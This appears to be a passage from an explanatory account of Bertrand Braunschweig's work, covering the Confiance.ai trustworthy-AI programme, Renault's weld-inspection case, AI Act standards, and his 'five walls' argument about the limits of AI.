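The managers' caution was reasonable, since these welds affect the safety of the vehicle and good average accuracy can hide the errors that matter. If one weld in a hundred is bad, software that passes every weld is right 99% of the time but catches no defects. Confiance.ai had to assemble evidence that could either satisfy the managers or show that they were right to refuse.

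The team first tested robustness. They took photographs with known answers, altered them to imitate faults such as dead pixels, loss of focus or a change in brightness, and ran the classifier again. For a disturbance of strength *s*, the accuracy is

A(s) = (number of altered photographs classified correctly) / (number of photographs)

Suppose a classifier gets 98% of photographs right when they are clear, 96% when they are slightly blurred and 70% when they are badly blurred. If the factory requires 95%, only slight blur is acceptable, and engineers must find out how much blur the real camera produces. The programme's researchers could plot accuracy against blur, but they needed Renault to say which disturbances were realistic and how the result related to its quality requirements.

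This kind of test covers only the disturbances that somebody thought of. It would not show how the classifier handles a new type of crack.

Some methods give a mathematical guarantee. The programme proposed, among others, 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖

Here *x* and *x′* are two photographs, and the right-hand side is the distance between them, calculated from their pixel values. If a positive score means "sound" and a photograph scores 0.3, no alteration smaller than 0.3 can change the verdict to "defective". The proof covers every such alteration, including ones nobody has tried, but it does not guarantee that the original verdict is correct.

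The second kind of evidence was the explanation map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced the verdict. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one patch at a time:

importance of a patch = score of the full photograph − score with the patch covered

If covering the weld cuts the score for "sound" from 0.95 to 0.40, the weld has an importance of 0.55. If covering the background cuts it only to 0.93, the background has an importance of 0.02. The team also tried LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE, which covers many random areas and averages the effects. Some of the software came from ANITI, the 3IA institute in Toulouse, so the national research programme was already contributing to Confiance.ai.

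In the example that Braunschweig and colleagues show, the classifier relied on a particular part of the weld. This helps to rule out the possibility that the network had learned to recognise something irrelevant, such as a background mark that happened to appear beside bad welds. But a map only shows where the network found its evidence. The network could still misinterpret that evidence, for example by missing a crack in the seam it relied on.

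Braunschweig and colleagues hoped that the maps would help convince the quality manager, although a plausible map may lead people to trust the system more than they should. After analysing and testing about a dozen explanation methods, they reported that none fully solved the problem.

Engineers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence. One way is an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "the system does not pass dangerous welds" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The programme's session at SafeAI, an AI safety workshop, included a talk on assurance cases, according to the slides *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI*. Another paper from the programme, *Engineering Dependable AI Systems*, describes a framework that models both how engineers develop and operate a system and the reasons to trust it.

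The partners worked on Renault's problem throughout the programme. In March 2024 IRT SystemX announced that they had used it for their first evaluation of the complete method, and that the tools had suited it perfectly. IRT SystemX did not say in the announcement whether the quality managers had changed their minds.

### The results in 2024

The partners presented their method and catalogue of tools on 7 March 2024 and made the method and the open-source components available to other companies and researchers. The method guides engineers from the first specification of a system to its operation. The tools fall into nine groups, including data management, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement. By its end, the programme had produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools, according to the organisation that inherited them.

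In another case from the announcement, Air Liquide used cameras to count gas bottles in its stock, but rain, snow and darkness caused errors. The company added a step that removed droplets and snowflakes from the images and turned night scenes into day scenes, so the counting model did not need retraining. SystemX reports precision above 98% but does not give the earlier figure. The image generator used in this step could in principle add or erase a bottle, so it also needs checking, although a miscount would not be serious.

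Thales worked on detecting objects in aerial photographs, a case closer to a critical system. The company added synthetic images to the training data and used the method's trust scores to evaluate and monitor performance. SystemX calls these "initial steps" towards industrial use.

The original roadmap was more ambitious. It started in 2021 with neural networks in low-criticality applications, such as those where a human remained in control, then added knowledge-based systems and medium-criticality applications. By 2024 it was to cover high-criticality applications and hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with written knowledge. But the method shown in March 2024 was for data-based systems, and the partners listed hybrid AI among the subjects that still needed research. They seem to have achieved a good deal on machine-learning components and much less on the roadmap's last stage.

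The programme did not cover generative AI. The partners had settled their plans in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The final white paper, IRT SystemX's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), acknowledges the omission but adds that some results still apply to generative AI, citing experience with image generation and a language-processing case. Methods for checking a classifier with a short list of possible answers are hard to apply to a model that can write almost anything.

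### The Franco-German label

Confiance.ai also tried to turn its work into a label that customers could recognise. In October 2022 it agreed with VDE, a German technology organisation, to create a joint label for trustworthy AI by 2023. VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) lists Bosch, Siemens, SAP and BASF among the German participants. Confiance.ai and VDE planned to make qualities such as transparency, fairness and robustness measurable, and to extend the label to the rest of Europe later.

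Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE remarked that people agreed easily on the principles but that the hard part was putting them into practice. The label's delay supports his view. In March 2024, after the target date, SystemX still described it as a future label. The work then moved into a wider group, the AI Trust Alliance, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*.

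### The European Trustworthy AI Association

The programme ended in September 2024. Six of its founding partners (Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) then led a year of preparation, with state support, for a permanent body to maintain the results. The body became the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit established in Brussels in September 2025. Like CO-LaN, it has to persuade companies to keep paying for shared tools after the grants end.

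By November 2025 more than 30 organisations had joined the European Trustworthy AI Association, including laboratories in Germany, Norway, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). About 30 open-source releases had come out during the preparatory year. For 2026 the association planned to recruit more members, add tools, support users and contribute to standards. According to its 2026 profile on a partnering website, it was still updating the tools, including for generative AI.

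The association also ran a public competition on weld inspection, using a case from an unnamed European carmaker. Over a few months and more than a thousand submissions, the best overall trust score rose from 30 to 85. The sponsor chose the qualities that made up the score and how to measure them, so the score reflects one company's priorities and is not a probability that the system is safe. Still, the competition let outside researchers work on the kind of problem that Renault had brought to the programme four years earlier.

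IRT SystemX has taken up the subjects Confiance.ai left open. Its *Industrial and responsible AI* announces a 48-month project on trust in generative and hybrid AI, with about ten industrial use cases. Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales are again among the partners.

Most of the evidence of industrial use comes from organisations that took part. Sopra Steria sells services for bringing trustworthy AI into production, Airbus Protect offers tools for complying with regulation, and SystemX runs a specialised master's course with the engineering school CentraleSupélec. Thales (2026) credits Confiance.ai with pioneering methods across several sectors in a white paper on its own method for engineering trustworthy AI. These accounts suggest that members found the work worth continuing, but none describes an authority certifying a product because its makers had used the method.

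The programme has more recently influenced work in railway engineering. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes continuously monitoring AI in trains by combining operational design domain (ODD), robustness and explainability. It refers readers to Confiance.ai publications by Mattioli and colleagues for detailed definitions of such a system.

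## His argument about the limits of AI, and his advisory and standards work

While coordinating Confiance.ai, Braunschweig gave talks about what could stop AI from advancing. One of them was *The five walls of Artificial Intelligence*, given at the Institut Pascal in April 2022. The programme lists his affiliation as BiLaB but does not explain the name, and his OECD profile does not mention it, so it is unclear what BiLaB does, when it began or whom it advises. A paper he published the same year lists his affiliation as IRT SystemX and gives the kind of email address that organisations assign to outside collaborators, so he may have worked there without being an employee.

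The OECD lists him as a former participant in ONE AI, its network of AI experts, and labels his profile "GPAI". GPAI, the Global Partnership on AI, is an initiative through which member governments draw on outside experts. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* describes four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Braunschweig's profile gives no dates and does not link him to any of these groups. GPAI's experts gave personal opinions and did not speak for their employers or for governments, so the label does not show that he represented France.

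### Standards for the AI Act

Braunschweig had led one large standards effort, CAPE-OPEN. No available source shows him in a similar role for AI at AFNOR, the French standards body, or at its European and international counterparts. The division of work within the Grand Défi may be one reason. The state gave the standards pillar to AFNOR, according to Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a report on workshops for French companies. Braunschweig worked on the technology pillar.

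The AI Act depends on standards because it sets its requirements in general terms. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in education or justice, to ensure that they are robust, but it does not specify a test. The European Commission therefore asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and AFNOR organises the French contribution. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies can show compliance in other ways, and they remain responsible for their systems in either case.

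This presumption gives the standards almost the force of regulation, as the legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac explained in AFIA's *Bulletin No 120* (2023). Critics object that private bodies write them without an open democratic process and then charge for copies. Ho-Dac added that representatives of large technology companies, many of them from outside Europe, made up most of the working groups. Small suppliers at the Hub France IA workshops feared they could hardly afford to buy and apply the standards.

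JTC 21 missed the deadline of 31 January 2025 set in the draft request. According to a May 2026 headline in ActuIA's *Ethics, Trust & Regulation*, Europe was delaying the high-risk obligations to December 2027. At the end of 2026, that leaves about a year to finish any missing standards. Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, the German organisation that had agreed to create a label with Confiance.ai, chaired JTC 21 in 2022. The programme therefore had a contact at the head of the committee, but this is not evidence that Braunschweig took part.

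In *AITA*, the preface to the papers of a March 2023 symposium, Braunschweig, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) observed that engineers were struggling to turn values into standards that an assessor could use. An assessor cannot measure fairness, for example, until somebody defines it. One possible definition is that a recruitment program must reject equally qualified men and women at the same rate. They called for social scientists and humanities scholars to help write such specifications.

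### Five walls and a third winter

Braunschweig's best-known argument dates from 2020, according to the Criteo AI Lab, part of a French advertising-technology company. He argues that AI is fast approaching five walls: trust, energy, safety, human interaction and "inhumanity", any one of which could halt it and bring on a third "AI winter". He says the first two winters came in the 1970s and 1990s, when research and development virtually stopped for lack of money and interest.

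Braunschweig's argument requires both that AI meet a problem it cannot get past and that funders and researchers then give up on the field. He gives evidence for the problems but says little about how they would lead to a loss of support. His own career complicates the history, because it shows that funding can disappear without a technical failure and that useful work can continue when it does. The oil companies that closed or shrank their AI teams in the late 1980s did so because their industry was in crisis, as he reported at the time. He and his co-editors filled two volumes on petroleum AI with work from conferences held in the 1990s, during what he calls a standstill.

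A third AI winter has not come. Braunschweig had warned of one if people failed to take precautions, but he gave no date. Continued progress could mean that people took those precautions, or that the walls were never as solid as he thought, so checking each wall separately is more useful than asking whether a winter came. He did this in 2025 at a Criteo symposium whose guests included a member of the French parliament, according to Criteo's *An Expert Community Where Every Voice Matters*.

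### Trust

Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier argued in *The wall of safety for AI* that people will reject AI systems they do not trust. They divided trust into technological factors, such as whether anyone can verify a system's conclusions, and sociological ones, such as its reputation or a label from a trusted third party. In *The five walls of AI, five years later*, his slides for the Criteo talk, Braunschweig (2025) instead divided the factors into three groups, covering technology, interactions, and social matters such as privacy and fairness.

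These qualities can conflict. To check whether a program treats ethnic groups equally, an engineer may need personal data that privacy rules restrict. The *AITA* preface says the balance depends on the application and its level of risk, and calls accuracy alone a "highly misleading" measure.

By 2025, Braunschweig could point to national AI strategies, research programmes including Confiance.ai, and that year's international AI summit in Paris, where trust was a theme. But he thought many problems remained, including robustness and the tendency of generative models to make things up.

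His original claim holds only in some settings. Renault's quality managers refused to rely on a weld classifier that performed very well, but the public took up chatbots in huge numbers even though it was widely known that they made false statements. Distrust stops AI mainly where mistakes have serious consequences and somebody has the authority to reject it. Those conditions apply to the critical systems that Confiance.ai worked on, but not to most consumer software.

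### Energy

Braunschweig and his co-authors relied on two studies for their argument about the energy wall. Strubell and colleagues (2019) compared the footprint of training a large language-processing network to that of five cars over their lifetimes. The figure included an automated search for the best network design, so it does not represent an ordinary training run.

The other study, by Thompson and colleagues (2020), makes a more general argument. They warned that the cost of computing would soon put important benchmark results out of reach if current trends continued. A simple formula shows why this could happen. Suppose a model's error *E* falls as the amount of computing *C* rises:

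E = k · C^(−a)

If *a* is 0.1, ten times as much computing cuts the error by only about a fifth, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as much. Energy use rises with computing unless the hardware improves, so each further gain takes far more energy than the last.

The forecast has failed. Companies have spent much more on computing than seemed likely in 2020 and have found more efficient methods, and models have passed one important benchmark after another.

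Energy still limits how fast the AI industry can grow. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. It projected that this would rise to about 945 by 2030, mainly because of AI, and warned that strained grids could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. Braunschweig was right to treat energy as a serious constraint, although it has not stopped progress in AI.

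### Safety, or security

The name of the third wall varies. In the text of *The wall of safety for AI*, Braunschweig and colleagues count five walls and call the third "safety", but their abstract lists safety and security separately, making six subjects. The section on the third wall is mostly about cybersecurity, and Braunschweig's 2025 slides use "(cyber)Security". Translation may explain the confusion, since the French word *sécurité* can mean safety or security.

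Their main example is the adversarial attack, in which somebody makes small changes to an input in order to change the result. Stickers can stop a network from recognising a stop sign, and faint noise can make it mistake a panda for a gibbon. Such small changes can work because a network adds up a great many inputs. Take a simplified classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by

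10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

which may be enough to reverse the verdict, although no pixel has changed visibly. Similar attacks work on text, sound and sensor readings. Attackers can also corrupt the training data, so that the network learns the wrong lesson from the start.

In 2025 Braunschweig wrote that these were "still the same issues", and added privacy, intellectual property and harmful content as new ones for generative AI. The problems are real, but his argument depends on their being a barrier, and AI has spread for years while they remained unsolved. Companies have dealt with the consequences themselves or passed them on to others.

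### Human interaction

A misunderstanding between a person and a machine can be dangerous. Braunschweig and his co-authors give the examples of a system that misreads an ambiguous instruction and targets a friendly vehicle or supplies the wrong medicine. They also cite work on automated driving by Daimler and other companies, which calls for designers to consider drivers' psychology. Explanations are also relevant to such misunderstandings, and the three authors note that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required them. This is one of Braunschweig's few published comments on the Act.

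His 2025 slides distinguish four forms of interaction: conversation, solving problems together, sharing a space with robots, and working with a robot as a teammate on a shared task. Language models had by then transformed conversation, and he listed the natural-language interface as progress. He also warned readers to "think of Level 4 autonomous driving", where a car drives itself under stated conditions without needing a person to take over. Engineers had already partly overcome that difficulty, since driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several cities. Robots that work alongside people are a better example of the wall, because a robot has to judge what its human partner is about to do as well as what the partner says.

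### Inhumanity

By "inhumanity" Braunschweig means that machines are not human, not that they are cruel. In 2022 he and his co-authors named common sense, causal reasoning and "System 2" thinking as abilities that people have naturally and AI systems lack. System 2 is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thought, while System 1 makes quick, automatic judgements. Causal reasoning means telling causes from correlations. Umbrellas and wet streets appear together, but closing the umbrellas would not dry the streets. Braunschweig and his co-authors thought the subject needed long-term research, so Confiance.ai left it out.

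This is the wall on which Braunschweig has conceded the most. In 2025 he accepted that large language models learn notions of common sense and seem to reason about causes, each time adding "but not like us". In 2022 he had argued that machines lacked these abilities, whereas by 2025 he was arguing that they had them in a non-human form. An engineer might reply that the form does not matter if the answers are right. Braunschweig's best defence would be that a system which reaches its answers differently may also fail where a person would not, and that users could not easily foresee when.

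Even rare failures matter if a system has to be right every time. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly and its errors fall at random. It would then answer five versions of a question correctly with probability

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86

It would get at least one version wrong about one time in seven.

By Braunschweig's own account in 2025, AI systems no longer simply lack common sense. They may not apply it reliably, which matters a great deal for camera-based systems in cars. But he lists reliability under trust, so this problem belongs more to his first wall than to his fifth.

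### Remedies and omissions

All five walls concern AI that disappoints people or stalls, not AI so capable that people lose control of it. Braunschweig and his co-authors mention *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell's book on that danger, only to say that they treat human-machine compatibility differently. He has no documented position on catastrophic risk. At the end of his 2025 talk, he asked the audience whether AI faced any other wall, and loss of control would have been an obvious candidate.

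Braunschweig (2023) wrote *Les cinq murs de l'intelligence artificielle* for the foresight journal *Futuribles* a few months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the publisher's summary, the remedies he recommended were better network architectures, combining numerical and symbolic models, and more work across disciplines. A better architecture could ease the energy problem by achieving the same result with less computing. Collaboration with psychologists and other social scientists would help most with trust and human interaction.

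His interest in combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow written rules, goes back to his years in the oil industry, when he edited chapters on hybrid systems. In a driverless car, a network could identify a pedestrian and a written rule could then forbid the car to move. The rule is easy to check, but it only works if the network detects the pedestrian.

The approach works best where a symbolic program can check the whole answer. Mathematicians now use language models to write proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker tests every step. If the formal statement matches the intended theorem, nobody has to trust the model that found the proof. No such checker exists for photographs of road scenes or welds, because no written rules fully define what a pedestrian or a sound weld looks like.
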